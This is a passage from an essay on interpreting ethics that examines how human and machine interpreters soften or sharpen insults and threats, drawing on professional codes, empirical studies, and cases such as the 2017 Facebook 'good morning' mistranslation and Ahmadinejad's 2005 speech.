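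Bartłomiejczyk argues that codes give no guidance on impoliteness, which leaves interpreters to decide case by case. AIIC's 2018 code gives none, but AUSIT's does, and Australian interpreters have to follow its Int4 at conferences too.

### Intervening openly in health care

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) published a code in 2004 that allows American health-care interpreters to do more than interpret. Viezzi quotes a clause saying that an interpreter "may be justified in acting as an advocate" if the patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk. Because the clause covers dignity, it could apply to insults. If a doctor says that patients like this one are too stupid to follow instructions, the interpreter may be entitled to object.

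The clause doesn't entitle the interpreter to replace the doctor's remark with a kinder one. The same code describes fidelity as a vow to stay faithful to the original message without adding, omitting or distorting anything. The interpreter can protest but still has to interpret the remark. A companion document from the council shows how interpreters can step out of their role, by telling everyone present that "I, the interpreter" did not understand and will ask for an explanation. NCIHC's draft of new standards has interpreters ask themselves whether a rendering is faithful even when they disagree with the message.

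Other codes reject advocacy, and the council itself recognizes that advocacy can do great harm. The council wants interpreters to advocate only when they see clear or consistent signs that something is wrong. The International Medical Interpreters Association also permits advocacy, but only when communication requires it.

### The new British code

Members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) adopted a new code on October 17, 2025. ITI's *Code of Professional Conduct* calls them "intercultural mediators" who should contribute to effective communication "in whatever way is most appropriate in the circumstances." Viezzi considers community interpreting and intercultural mediation completely different professions.

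The accuracy clause has also become looser. The 2016 version required members to interpret "faithfully, accurately and impartially", whereas the new one requires them not to "materially alter or omit" any of the meaning. Robertson, who led the revision, explains in *More than rules* (2025) that the drafting group wanted to rely more on professional judgment and less on rigid rules.

Softening an insult falls into this gap. An interpreter who turns the elder's "Friday" into "the end of the week" has clearly altered the meaning materially. Whether leaving out "son of a liar" is also material depends on whether contempt counts as part of the meaning, and conscientious members could disagree about that. The phrase "effective communication" doesn't settle the question either, because a calm conversation is hardly effective if one man has missed a threat.

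### How the setting shapes the rules

These differences largely follow from where interpreters work. A court needs the exact words because it uses them to decide questions such as whether a witness is credible or a remark was a threat. It also keeps a record, and it doesn't need the two sides to get along. The interpreter's loyalty is also clear, at least formally. In Indiana, for example, interpreters are officers of the court whether the state or one of the parties pays them.

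At a conference, the organizers usually want the delegates to keep talking, and there may be no record of the interpreting. AIIC requires anyone recording it to get the interpreter's written permission first. Delegations sometimes bring their own interpreters, which affects loyalties even under AUSIT's strict Australian code. AUSIT interpreters normally tell all participants about side comments, but in business or intergovernmental meetings where parties have their own interpreters, an interpreter may pass the other side's asides to their own party.

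Doctors and patients generally want the same outcome, and Mikkelson accepts that this could justify a different standard for medical interpreters. That reason is weaker when doctor and patient are in conflict. Even in a hospital, a patient who accuses a surgeon of negligence is more like a litigant than like someone having a check-up.

The quarrel over the well doesn't fit any of these settings. Like delegates at a conference, the two men may need to keep talking. But the leader also has to decide by Friday whether the elder's threat is real, so he needs the exact words as much as a judge does.

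### Applying the codes to a machine

The part of each code that covers the rendering applies to AI systems without much change. Anyone who has a recording and knows both languages can check a rendering against Int4 or Indiana's ban on toning down in the same way, whether it came from a human interpreter or a body camera.

The rest of each code is written for a person who can exercise judgment. A language model's choices come from its training instead, so the more a code leaves to judgment, the less it restrains a machine. A company could defend almost any default setting as "most appropriate in the circumstances", in the words of ITI's code, but would struggle to reconcile habitual softening with Int4.

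AUSIT interpreters who find something unclear must ask the speaker to repeat or explain it, and tell everybody that they are doing so. Developers can build software that does this. The phone app in the Pennsylvania search instead translated whatever it had recorded as soon as someone paused.

An interpreter whose beliefs make it hard to be impartial must decline the job or offer to withdraw. Preference training that makes a model polite also gives it a comparable bias in every conversation, and the model can't withdraw, so the police department or court that uses it has to decide when to call in a human interpreter.

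Professional bodies can discipline their members, but they have no such power over a device that interprets, such as a body camera. The International Federation of Translators (FIT) raised this problem in 2024 when it opposed a Czech bill on foreign residents that would have let officials use a "certified technical device" in place of an official interpreter. FIT pointed out that a device, unlike a human interpreter, cannot be liable for mistakes, and argued that its suppliers should be liable instead. The bill let foreigners object to a bad translation only until the interpreted proceeding ended. FIT noted that neither the foreigner nor the officer would usually know both languages, so neither could tell that there was anything to object to. In Indiana, by contrast, an interpreter who notices a mistake after the testimony is over must still correct it on the record.

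### What professional bodies want from AI interpreting

The American Translators Association (ATA) accepts AI for predictable, low-risk material. But in a May 2025 statement, it warned that AI output can look accurate to people who don't know the language, and insisted on trained professionals for legal, medical and other high-stakes work. EULITA, a European association of legal interpreters and translators, opposes any use of AI for court interpreting unless a qualified professional checks the result. *Speaking Up*, a July 2026 post from ATA's Interpreters Division, calls AI interpreting a "transformative, and sometimes threatening, challenge." AIIC has campaigned on the theme that AI is only a tool, but it has also produced a decision tree to help members advise clients about automatic speech translation, according to *A Guide To Help You Talk to Interpreting Clients About AI*.

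These organizations represent people who compete with the machines, so their warnings need outside support. *AUSIT Position Statement* (Hlavac, 2025), the most detailed statement, offers some by reporting a test in which the World Health Organization's interpreting team ran 90 speeches through Wordly, a commercial AI interpreting tool, in six major languages. The scores ranged from 5% to 83%, and only one rendering got above the pass mark of 75%. The delivery was monotonous and inexpressive, and the tool lagged as much as 32 seconds behind the speaker, compared with less than five for human interpreters. However, the testers were also language professionals, and the results are too old to describe the best systems of late 2026. The test also measured general quality, so a low score doesn't show that Wordly softened anything.

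End-to-end systems can in principle keep some of a speaker's tone, so Hlavac goes too far in asserting that machine interpreting does not reproduce tone, emphasis or facial expression at all.

AUSIT says organizations that provide interpreting must tell users when they are using AI, let them refuse it without penalty, explain how to complain, and let them switch to a human interpreter at any time. These demands go further than Calgary's rule that officers must disclose that the translation doesn't come from a certified interpreter. But a driver stopped at 3 a.m. gains little from the right to switch unless the officer can reach an interpreter by phone. AUSIT also expects human interpreters to monitor or regularly audit AI tools, including how well the tools convey tone and intent.

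Such audits matter because ATA, FIT and AUSIT mostly warn about machine errors, and a model that tends to make speech more polite may make few obvious ones. Its sentences would be fluent and its facts correct, so a user would have even less reason to complain than the foreigner in the Czech bill. An auditor would find the softening only by comparing the force of the original words with that of the rendering, preferably in conversations where people had lost their tempers.

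Companies may also claim to follow a code without changing anything. *The Diaspora of Interpreter Ethics*, an article in the language industry trade publication MultiLingual, argues that such claims mostly serve to make language companies look credible. A police department can test an AI company's claim to follow AUSIT's code by asking for recordings of insults and threats along with the system's renderings, and having a bilingual interpreter check them against Int4.

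## Insults

A bilingual interpreter who checks a body camera's translations against Int4 has to judge how rude each one should have been. A dictionary is little help, because two words with the same definition can differ greatly in how much they offend, as with "donkey" in the earlier example. A faithful translation of an insult, which is seldom the literal one, offends the listener about as much as the original would offend someone who understood it.

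### Matching the strength of an insult

In *Name-calling and jokes*, Polskaya (2007) looks back on interpreting for Russian businessmen from the early 1990s onward. She writes that some serious terms of abuse in English sound casual in Russian, and some deeply insulting Russian words can be neutral in English.

*Interpreting swearwords in police interviews and perceived offensiveness of insults* (Hijazo-Gascón, Gómez-Bedoya and Filipovic, 2024) compares how offensive insults seem to speakers of Spanish and British English. The researchers were concerned that a mistranslated insult could change how serious an offence looks to the police. They had 36 interpreting students translate 30 insults in three contexts, then asked 204 British and 178 Spanish speakers how offensive each insult was, and found that the two groups' ratings differed.

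Interpreters could use ratings like these to match an insult's strength. Suppose Spanish speakers rate an insult 6 out of 7, and British speakers rate its dictionary equivalent only 3 (the numbers are invented). The interpreter should then look for an English insult rated closer to 6, even if it mocks something else. The match will be rough, since the two groups may use the scale differently, and people might rate a word 6 when a stranger says it but 1 when a friend does.

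The elder's "You are a liar and the son of a liar" contains no swear words, but in his culture men might fight over it. If the leader spoke English, a literal translation would sound quaint, because English speakers rarely insult a man by calling his father a liar. The translation would then soften the insult even though every word was correct.

Literal translation can also make words harsher. In *Impoliteness*, Felberg (2016) quotes an interpreter in Norway who said that "I will kill him!" does not necessarily express a real threat in Bosnian. The interpreter had sometimes translated such outbursts word for word, and gave an emergency child welfare measure as an example of the consequences.

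### What interpreters do with insults

The European Parliament publishes recordings of its debates with the interpreting, so researchers can compare insults with their renderings. Bartłomiejczyk examined more than four years of speeches by Nigel Farage and two other members of the British party UKIP, and their simultaneous interpretation into Polish. She counted 293 "impoliteness events" in five hours and 13 minutes of speech, or one every 64 seconds. Each event has a single target, so Farage telling Herman Van Rompuy, the new President of the European Council, that he had "the charisma of a damp rag" was one event, and calling Van Rompuy's native Belgium "pretty much a non-country" was another.

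| What the Polish interpreters did | Share of the 293 events |
|---|---|
| Kept the effect | 22.87% |
| Weakened it | 62.46% |
| Removed it | 10.24% |
| Strengthened it | 4.44% |

Interpreters softened or omitted nearly three in four insults. They strengthened a few, and almost all of these made up for softening elsewhere in the same speech.

Many of the changes were small. One speaker told Martin Schulz, a German member, that he wanted him sacked, and added "I want you all fired!" The interpreter said in Polish that Schulz would lose his job, and "we all will". This turned a wish into a prediction, used a milder verb, and included the speaker among those who would lose their jobs. Other changes look like plain errors. When a speaker attacking the Parliament's "veneer of democracy" said "I don't trust this place", the interpreter said "I believe in real democracy." Bartłomiejczyk suspects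 that the interpreter caught only the word "democracy" and guessed the rest.

Her figures show how often interpreters softened insults, but not by how much. A typical event contained several attacks on the same target, and "weakened" covers everything from leaving out one "sir" to making a sentence nearly harmless. The three politicians were also unusually rude, and she studied only one language pair.

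Felberg invited 36 interpreters who worked in Norway's public services between Norwegian and Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin or Serbian to take a survey, and 28 replied. Half said that members of the public had been rude to them, and 11 said the same of public employees. They reported handling rude speech by finding an equivalent, announcing that the speaker was cursing, or ignoring it. In the larger survey by Felberg and Šarić, finding an equivalent was the most common approach, 13 answers involved commenting on the rudeness, and only a few mentioned omitting it or toning it down. Nobody described deliberately making an insult worse.

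Some of the Norwegian interpreters may flatter themselves, but working conditions also differ. Interpreters in public services mostly work consecutively, with short turns, while those in the Parliament have to keep up with a politician who may be reading a prepared speech at full speed.

### Why interpreters soften insults

Time pressure is part of the explanation. In *Specialised Experts in Court*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 50 Mandarin-English interpreters work on a simulated Australian drug trial over Zoom. They scored how well each interpreter kept the manner of speech, including hesitations, hedges, levels of politeness, and emotional or vulgar expressions. Consecutive interpreters scored higher than simultaneous ones, and the mode of interpreting accounted for 17.5% of the variation left after allowing for the experiment's other factors. One simultaneous interpreter explained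 that such features "happened in a split second." The score combines vulgar words with hesitations and other features, so it doesn't show how well the interpreters kept insults in particular.

More experienced interpreters also did better in this test. That suggests interpreters can learn to keep the manner of speech, although people who are good at it may stay in the job longer.

Bartłomiejczyk thinks softening is too common in the Parliament for overload to explain all of it. Some interpreters may see themselves as peacemakers, and others may be censoring themselves, perhaps without realizing it. Polskaya describes automatically censoring herself when she interpreted for a boss with a volatile temper. "Why the hell did you do that" became "This may have been an inappropriate course of action." She turned "I don't give a fuck" into "I am not sure that you fully grasp the problem", which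 also changed the content, since he was talking about his own indifference, not anyone's understanding.

Both sides noticed the softening. The foreign partners heard a menacing voice followed by a polite sentence, and the boss, who knew no English, complained that "these idiots" weren't getting his full meaning. Polskaya then tried to translate his abuse word for word, but she still added "excuse me" and "maybe" against her will. The boss tried a male interpreter, hoping he would swear more freely. The man was horrified, tried to explain that people shouldn't talk like that in official situations, and soon lost the job.

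Interpreters also soften insults to protect themselves. They have to say the insult in the first person to someone who may be sitting a meter away. Some worry about how swearing makes them look, and some about their safety. One of Felberg's interpreters said that clients who expect an ally may threaten an interpreter who doesn't support them, or let down the interpreter's tires.

Distress can also lead interpreters to soften insults. According to an article in The Linguist (2021), a magazine for language professionals, legal interpreters who repeatedly deal with human tragedy may suffer vicarious trauma and try to detach themselves from abusive words. When a witness repeats a husband's sexual insult, an interpreter might then say "he told me I didn't look good", which would make the husband sound unkind to the court rather than abusive.

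Other interpreters soften on principle. According to AUSIT's description of a webinar by Sandra Hale, a leading researcher on court interpreting, some think swearing doesn't affect the core message, and others say their moral values or beliefs prevent them from repeating it. The first argument holds when a driver swears about the weather, but when someone swears at another person, the contempt is often the core of the message.

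An AI interpreter can learn to soften insults even though it has no property to protect and suffers no trauma. Preference training can give it something like Polskaya's habit of courtesy. It can also learn softening from human interpreters if it is trained on recordings like those Bartłomiejczyk studied, in which the interpreters usually weakened or removed the insult.

### How politeness changes the way listeners judge a speaker

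For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson spent seven months observing American courts and recorded 114 hours of interpreted proceedings. She analyzed only interpreting between Spanish and English. She found that interpreters made witnesses' answers and lawyers' questions harsher or softer, mostly without realizing it. Most professional interpreters regarded vocabulary as their main linguistic problem and paid little attention to tone.

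To test whether such changes mattered, Berk-Seligson played mock jurors recorded Spanish testimony with different English interpretations and asked them how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy the witness was. The changes could be as small as rendering a witness's "No" as "No, sir", an example given in Open University's *Remaining impartial*. Mock jurors judged witnesses more favorably when the interpreter added politeness like this. Berk-Seligson concluded in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (2002) that an interpreter who changes a witness's politeness also changes the jurors' impression of that witness.

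*How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions* (Tang, 2023) summarizes her other experiments, which gave mixed results. Mock jurors also thought more highly of a witness whose interpreter used very formal English, but less highly of one whose interpreter added hedges such as "I think" or "sort of". Different kinds of softening can therefore have opposite effects on the speaker's reputation. If the same pattern holds for insults, "With respect, sir, you are a liar" would make the elder seem more credible, and "It seems to me that you may be lying" would make him seem less so. Either way, the interpreter would create an impression he did not choose. The mock jurors were judging testimony, though, and an opponent who has just been insulted may react differently.

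Nakamura (2008), in *Impacts of Interpreters on Mock Judges*, deals more directly with hostile speech. In September 2007, researchers in Japan staged a trial over an injury, with a script in which the victim's side used plenty of slang and foul language. The two interpreters left out or edited some of it and added hesitations of their own. The mock judges formed an impression that favored the victim, and Nakamura describes the interpreters as a cushion that absorbed the impact of the vulgar words. Both interpreters had formal training, so she doubts that lack of skill explains these changes. But the study covered a single mock trial and had no comparison group of judges who heard the foul language unsoftened, so it can't show how much the softening contributed to the judges' impression.

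Tang reports that Hale's courtroom research found a less obvious kind of distortion. Interpreters tended to drop seemingly trivial features of witnesses' speech that affect how people evaluate a witness, and they added hesitations that weren't in the original. As a result, a witness may seem more or less confident than he was.

Tang tested how an interpreter's hesitations affect listeners in Taiwan, where ordinary citizens now help decide verdicts and sentences in serious criminal cases. She played recordings of a mock trial to two groups of volunteers, with more hedges and hesitations in one group's interpreting. The group that heard the more hesitant version found the defendant less trustworthy and his testimony less convincing, and on average recommended a harsher sentence. Yet both groups were generally satisfied with the interpreting. People who heard the smoother version mostly praised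 its neutrality, while those who heard the hesitant one praised it for conveying the defendant's emotion. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an interpreter, human or machine, has kept the speaker's manner.

### Mangino's five steps

Mangino (2021) trains interpreters to handle insults. Her procedure, which draws on research into swearing in 25 languages, has five steps:

1. Consider where and when the speaker said the words, and decide whether they are an insult, a joke, a verbal ritual or an innocent interjection.
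2. Identify the topic of the taboo word in the speaker's culture, and find the equivalent taboo topic in the listener's.
3. Choose the best equivalent in the listener's language.
4. Take account of gestures, volume, hesitation and other signals besides the words.
5. Give the rendering.

In the dispute at the well, the first step is easy. The elder's words are an insult, because armed men are quarreling over water in front of witnesses and he isn't joking. The insult is about dishonesty and descent. English also has insults about descent, but the common ones concern a man's mother or his illegitimacy. "You lying bastard" would convey the anger and a trace of the topic, but it adds a swear word that the elder didn't use and no longer accuses the leader's family of lying. "You're a liar from a family of liars" keeps that accusation, and an English speaker might say it in anger. It widens the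 charge from the father to the whole family, which is acceptable if the original is a stock phrase, but not if the elder is referring to something the father did. At the fourth step, the interpreter notices that the elder is shouting and pointing, and so says the sentence loudly and without a pause, but doesn't need to point.

The procedure doesn't cover cases where one word is closest in topic and another is closest in strength. The choice here was to keep the topic and lose a little strength. In a police interview about a man's language, strength might matter more.

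A simultaneous interpreter can't go through five steps while a politician is still talking. Mangino therefore wants interpreters to learn this kind of analysis during their initial training, and to check their choices beforehand in a corpus, a large collection of real language use. A language model's training data may include thousands of insults and the contexts in which people use them. But if the model works from a transcript, it doesn't have the shouting needed for step four.

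### Slurs and other hard cases

A slur attacks a group, and often the person who hears it too. One UKIP speaker said an EU overseer would consist of "ignorant bureaucrats, Scandinavian housewives, Bulgarian mafia and Romanian peg-makers". The Polish interpreter said "halfwits, housewives and I don't know who else". Bartłomiejczyk admires this as a skilful generalization. The rendering is still rude, and "halfwits" is arguably ruder than "ignorant bureaucrats", but Polish listeners couldn't tell that the speaker had insulted Scandinavians, Bulgarians and Romanians.

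An interpreter who renders a slur has to convey which group it attacks and how much contempt it expresses. If the listener's language has a slur for the same group with about the same strength, that word is the faithful rendering, however unpleasant it is to say. If it doesn't, the interpreter can name the group and add an insulting adjective. "Idiot" would be inadequate, because the listener wouldn't know that the speaker had attacked him for his ethnicity. A police officer may need to know this too, since it can decide whether an assault counts as a hate crime.

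Interpreters can also introduce a slur while trying to match an insult. One interpreter in Felberg and Šarić's survey gave the example of an accused man who told a judge "blet, tu meningitas", an expletive followed by a word for meningitis. The interpreter rendered it as "Faen, for en mongo", which the researchers translate as "Fuck, what an idiot." The Norwegian is similarly crude and refers to a medical condition, but "mongo" comes from an old term for people with Down's syndrome, a group the accused hadn't mentioned. An ordinary Norwegian word for a fool would have been safer, though perhaps weaker.

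When an insult has no equivalent, an interpreter can describe it. One of the Norwegian interpreters uses the closest swear word or else explains the expression's "social meaning". A listener who hears the explanation understands how serious the insult was, but doesn't feel it in the same way. Interpreters can also restore the lost force elsewhere in the speech, as Bartłomiejczyk's interpreters sometimes did. This works best when both remarks have the same target, because a harsher word for the Commission doesn't make up for a milder one about Belgium.

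Friendly swearing poses the reverse problem, because it shouldn't sound hostile in translation, and a filter that reacts to swear words can't tell it from an attack. Mangino describes a young interpreter helping foreign engineers install a gas turbine at a Mexican refinery. The most senior local technician introduced himself as "Don Chingón", a vulgar way of saying he was the top expert, and his team burst out laughing. The interpreter froze. She told the lead engineer, a Welshman, that a woman shouldn't use such words in front of men, but he insisted on knowing exactly what people said to him. She then translated it as "I am the bloody expert in this yard, nice to meet you." The engineer laughed and shook the man's hand. A polite version ("I am the senior technician") would have described the man's job accurately, but the engineer would have missed the joke and the invitation to joke back.

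Sometimes the insult is aimed at the interpreter. Felberg describes a Bosnian mother in Norway who asked a pediatrician for help with two hyperactive boys. The doctor ignored her, swore at the interpreter, and demanded that the interpreter make the mother understand she would have to leave the country. The interpreter eventually withdrew. The swearing also showed how the doctor was treating the mother, so she had a reason to want to hear it. A faithful rendering would include it and make clear whom the doctor was addressing.

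Insults aimed at the interpreter are harder for a machine to handle, because people may swear at it as casually as they swear at other machines. A driver who mutters "stupid thing" at a translating body camera isn't insulting the officer who wears it, but the officer may take it as an insult when a synthetic voice repeats the words. A human interpreter could explain, "He means me." If a device can't determine the target, it should translate the words and show the officer that the target is unclear.

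## Threats

A listener learns from a threat what the speaker is going to do, and often how to prevent it, while an insult conveys what the speaker thinks of him. The leader at the well misses some contempt if an interpreter softens "son of a liar", but he may keep his men there past Friday without knowing the risk if the interpreter softens "or we will".

Threats are usually easier to translate than insults, because their force depends less on finding an equally hurtful word. Apart from idioms that only sound like threats, such as the Bosnian "I will kill him!", most threats are about as clear in one language as in another, so an interpreter has less excuse for failing to convey one.

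### The parts of a threat

A threat can have five parts, and a rendering has to keep each one that the speaker included.

| Part | In the elder's threat | A rendering that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The elder's men | "Somebody will take your men off." |
| Act | Taking the leader's men off the well | "Or there will be difficulties." |
| Condition | Only if they haven't left | "We're going to take your men off." |
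| Deadline | Friday | "Leave soon, or we'll take them off." |
| Commitment | "We will" | "We might have to take them off." |

Dropping the condition makes the threat harsher, since the leader no longer hears that he can avoid a fight by leaving. The opposite mistake is to add a condition. Christensen points out in *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act* (2019) that many threats don't have one. In a collection of 470 written threats from US cases, only about a quarter were conditional. An interpreter who turns "I'm going to kill you" into "I'll kill you if you keep this up" gives the listener a false sense of control.

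Commitment is the easiest part of a threat to weaken, because changing "will" to "may" is enough. The linguist Tammy Gales found that "will" and "shall" were more common in threats that people didn't carry out than in threats they did. She also found that professionals who assess threats expect the opposite, taking "will" as a sign of commitment and milder wording as a sign that the person won't act. People who did act often used milder language, which shifted the blame or left room to negotiate. Adverbs of certainty were more common in the threats that people carried out, which fits the professionals' expectations better. Tompkinson, who reviews this research in *Spoken Threats from Production to Perception*, takes it as evidence of a gap between what threats mean and how even experts read them. An interpreter who tones down a threat because it doesn't sound serious is relying on the same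 kind of impression.

### Warnings, predictions and bluster

According to Christensen, a speaker giving a warning has no influence over the harm and doesn't want it to happen. "If your men stay past Friday, the flood will cut them off" is a warning. A prediction only says what will happen, whether or not the speaker wants it. "If your men stay past Friday, there will be bloodshed" is a prediction from a passing trader, but probably a threat from the elder, whose men would carry it out.

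The interpreter should leave that sentence as open as the speaker did. "We will shed your blood" makes the threat more explicit, and "I'm afraid there could be bloodshed" makes it sound like a worried friend's advice. Speakers often choose such wording so they can later deny making a threat. In an American case that Tompkinson discusses, Don Tyner asked Vernon Hyde, whose son was named David, "How's David?" An FBI analyst called the question a serious threat, while a linguist for the defense argued that it was only a question. An interpreter should keep it as the same short question, because "I hope David is well" would make it friendlier and "Think of David" would make it a threat.

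Bluster is threatening talk that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe, such as "I'm going to kill you" over a game of Scrabble. A bluffer, by contrast, wants to be believed. In March 2016, Seif Eldin Mustafa hijacked an EgyptAir plane and threatened to blow it up with a belt that turned out to contain no explosives. The people on board took the threat seriously, as he wanted them to. An interpreter on that plane would have had no way to know what was in the belt, and so would have had to render the threat at full strength.

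Tompkinson distinguishes making a threat from communicating one. A speaker makes a threat by intending his words as one, but communicates it only if the hearer takes them that way. The elder whose ultimatum reaches the leader as a courteous request has made a threat without communicating it.

### How softening can start a fight

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, treats a threat as a game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish him. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so the victim has a reason to doubt it. The threatener therefore has to make the threat plausible enough to work.

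In a simple version, a listener gives way if

believed chance of attack × cost of being attacked > cost of giving way

Suppose the leader would lose 10 in an attack and 4 by giving up the well (the numbers are invented). He should give way if he thinks the chance of attack is above 0.4. A faithful rendering of the elder's threat convinces him that the chance is 0.6. His expected loss from staying is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 4, so he withdraws his men. After a softened rendering, he puts the chance at 0.2. His expected loss from staying is then only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so his men stay. If the elder meant what he said, they fight on Saturday, and the leader loses 10 instead of the 4 he would have lost after a faithful rendering.

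The elder is also worse off. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat that fails harms the person who made it. The elder now has to fight or look weak, although his threat failed only because the leader never heard it.

Softening doesn't always change the outcome. If it lowers the leader's estimate from 0.9 to 0.5, he still gives way. But the interpreter doesn't know what the well is worth to the leader, so it can't tell how much softening is safe.

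Suppose the elder is bluffing. He says without much conviction that his men "may have to do something", and a faithful rendering leaves the leader's estimate of the chance of attack at 0.2. The leader stays, the elder does nothing, and nobody gets hurt. An interpreter who renders the bluff as "we'll kill every one of you" raises the estimate to 0.6, and the leader gives up the well needlessly. The result is worse if his people have no other water and he can't give it up. Suppose he could instead attack first, with a loss of 5. At 0.2 he would wait, since waiting has an expected loss of 2. At 0.6 the expected loss from waiting is 6, so the sharpened rendering leads him to start a fight that the elder never planned.

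However, the leader's loss from giving way is not fixed, which is the best argument for softening in this example. Part of the 4 may be humiliation. If a courteous rendering lets him withdraw with his honor intact, the loss might fall to 1, and then even a 0.2 chance of attack is enough to make him leave. But an interpreter could get most of this benefit by softening the insult and leaving the threat unchanged. The calculation also leaves out anger, which may make a man who has just heard his father insulted stay and fight whatever the odds.

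### The 2017 Facebook arrest

Facebook's automatic translation once turned a greeting into a threat. On October 15, 2017, the Palestinian worker mentioned earlier posted "good morning" from a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with a photograph of himself smiling beside the bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette. Magid reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017) for The Times of Israel that a police spokeswoman confirmed officers had arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him when the suspicion proved false.

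Most of the other details came from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Police would neither confirm nor deny its account, according to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Haaretz reported that Facebook had translated the post as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Magid wrote that the Arabic phrases for "good morning to you all" and "hurt them" differ by one letter. Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested several other explanations, including that the Arabic verb has a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning", but nobody settled what caused the error.

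"Attack them" does not specify an attacker, a condition or a deadline. The police apparently inferred the attacker and the method from the photograph, since attackers had used bulldozers before. Added toxicity, meaning offensive content that was not in the source, is especially dangerous when it resembles a threat, because people look for evidence that fits the threat.

The police discovered this mistake while questioning the man. When a translation removes a threat, nobody makes an arrest or asks questions that would reveal the error. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to whether machines sharpen threats more often than they soften them.

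### What Ahmadinejad said about Israel

On October 26, 2005, Iran's new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, spoke at a Tehran conference called "World Without Zionism". He quoted Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, as saying *in rezhim-e eshghalgar-e Qods bayad az safhe-ye ruzegar mahv shavad*, or roughly "this regime occupying Jerusalem must be erased from the page of time." Iran's state news agency translated this into English as a call to wipe Israel "off the map", and media around the world repeated that translation.

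Arash Norouzi, an artist who runs The Mossadegh Project, argues in *WIPED OFF THE MAP* that Ahmadinejad never said "map", "wipe out" or "Israel". He is right that the sentence does not contain the Persian word for a map. Khomeini's original phrase was about the "scene" of time, and Ahmadinejad changed "scene" to "page". But the "map" reading came from within Iran. Middle East Forum's *Just How Far Did They Go* includes a 2006 analysis by the New York Times journalist Ethan Bronner, whom the Tehran political scientist Ahmad Zeidabadi told that people had interpreted the phrase as "map" since the early days of the revolution. Hard-liners had also used a Persian slogan about wiping Israel off the geographical map.

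The verb is also in dispute. Jonathan Steele, a Guardian columnist, defended "vanish" in *Lost in Translation*, taking his wording from Juan Cole, a Middle East historian. Two bilingual Iranians told Bronner that "wipe" was more accurate because the Persian verb is active and transitive. The quoted sentence doesn't support their claim about the grammar, because *mahv shavad* combines a word for erasure with "become" and doesn't identify who does the erasing. Still, "be erased" keeps more of the violence than "vanish", which sounds like something that happens by itself.

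Cole took "regime" to mean that Ahmadinejad wanted the Israeli state to collapse, and did not read the phrase as a call for war. Others took Ahmadinejad's refusal to say Israel's name as a deeper rejection. An article from the Hoover Institution argues that Iranian leaders use such phrases for the country itself, and reports that the Iranian newscaster who introduced the speech said "Israel". Translating the phrase as "Israel" makes the target clearer but hides Ahmadinejad's refusal to say the name.

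Even with the harshest wording, the sentence lacks most parts of a threat. It has no actor, condition or deadline, and "must" expresses a demand, which is weaker than a commitment to act. Dan Meridor, Israel's deputy prime minister, accepted in a 2012 interview that Iran's leaders had not said "we'll wipe it out" (Common Dreams, *Israel's Deputy Prime Minister Admits Ahmadinejad Never Said Israel Should Be Wiped*, 2012). In his account, they had said that Israel should be removed. Seven years after the speech, when he had good reason to sound milder, Ahmadinejad himself said that he wanted "occupation" wiped away (The Iran Primer, *Ahmadinejad in New York for U.N. Assembly*).

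The other side's best evidence comes from context. In 2003 Iran paraded a missile that could reach Israel, and a banner on the missile called for Israel's elimination. Michael Axworthy, who had run the Iran section of the British Foreign Office, said that the slogan's meaning was "pretty clear" when it appeared on missiles. Within a week of the speech, the American diplomat Martin Indyk argued in *Iran’s Bluster isn’t a Bluff* (2005) that the world should take Ahmadinejad seriously. Bronner concluded that Ahmadinejad did seem to have called for Israel to be wiped off the map, but that it remained an open question whether this was a call for war.

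An interpreter in the hall should have said "this regime occupying Jerusalem must be erased from the page of time", and made clear that Ahmadinejad was quoting Khomeini. This rendering is openly hostile and leaves the listener to judge what Iran would do. Banners and missiles are relevant to that judgment, but an interpreter who chooses a harsher verb because of them makes the judgment for the listener.

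### Threats as evidence in court

Countries define criminal threats differently. Christensen explains that Danish law requires the words to be fit to cause serious fear, while a British law on threats to kill requires that the speaker intended the other person to fear that he would carry it out. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that people would take his words as a threat. An interpreter who softens a threat can mislead a court under any of these tests, because the softened words are less frightening and make the speaker's intent harder to see.

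Small differences in wording can affect whether a remark sounds like a threat. Tompkinson describes a 2012 English trial in which a man was charged with repeating an earlier threat to kill. While in police custody, he had told an officer that he would "do summat [something] about it" once he was out, and that he wouldn't need guns for it. If he had been speaking another language, an interpreter could have made him sound innocent with "I'll sort it out" or guilty with "I'll get him."

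The officer in that case also cited the man's aggressive tone, but tone is uncertain evidence. A Danish defendant accused of threatening to cut a colleague's throat said that people often thought he was angry because he had a deep voice. The court convicted him anyway. An officer who uses a translating body camera hears the tone from the speaker and the translated words from the camera, and may later remember them as a single utterance.

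Christensen analyzed only written threats, partly because people are bad at remembering speech word for word. A witness to an interpreted threat may remember the interpreter's words perfectly and still not know what the speaker said.

In Indiana courts, anyone who thinks the interpreter has made a mistake during testimony must raise it out of the jury's hearing. The judge first decides whether the disputed wording matters. If it could be prejudicial, the judge hears from both lawyers, the interpreter and any other experts, rules on the correct rendering, and has the record changed if necessary.

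### When an interpreter hears a credible threat

If the person in danger is listening, the interpreter's first safety measure is to render the threat fully and promptly. This doesn't warn someone who isn't listening. For example, a defendant might tell his lawyer through an interpreter that he will burn down his wife's house that night. The lawyer hears the threat but the defendant's wife doesn't, and the conversation is confidential.

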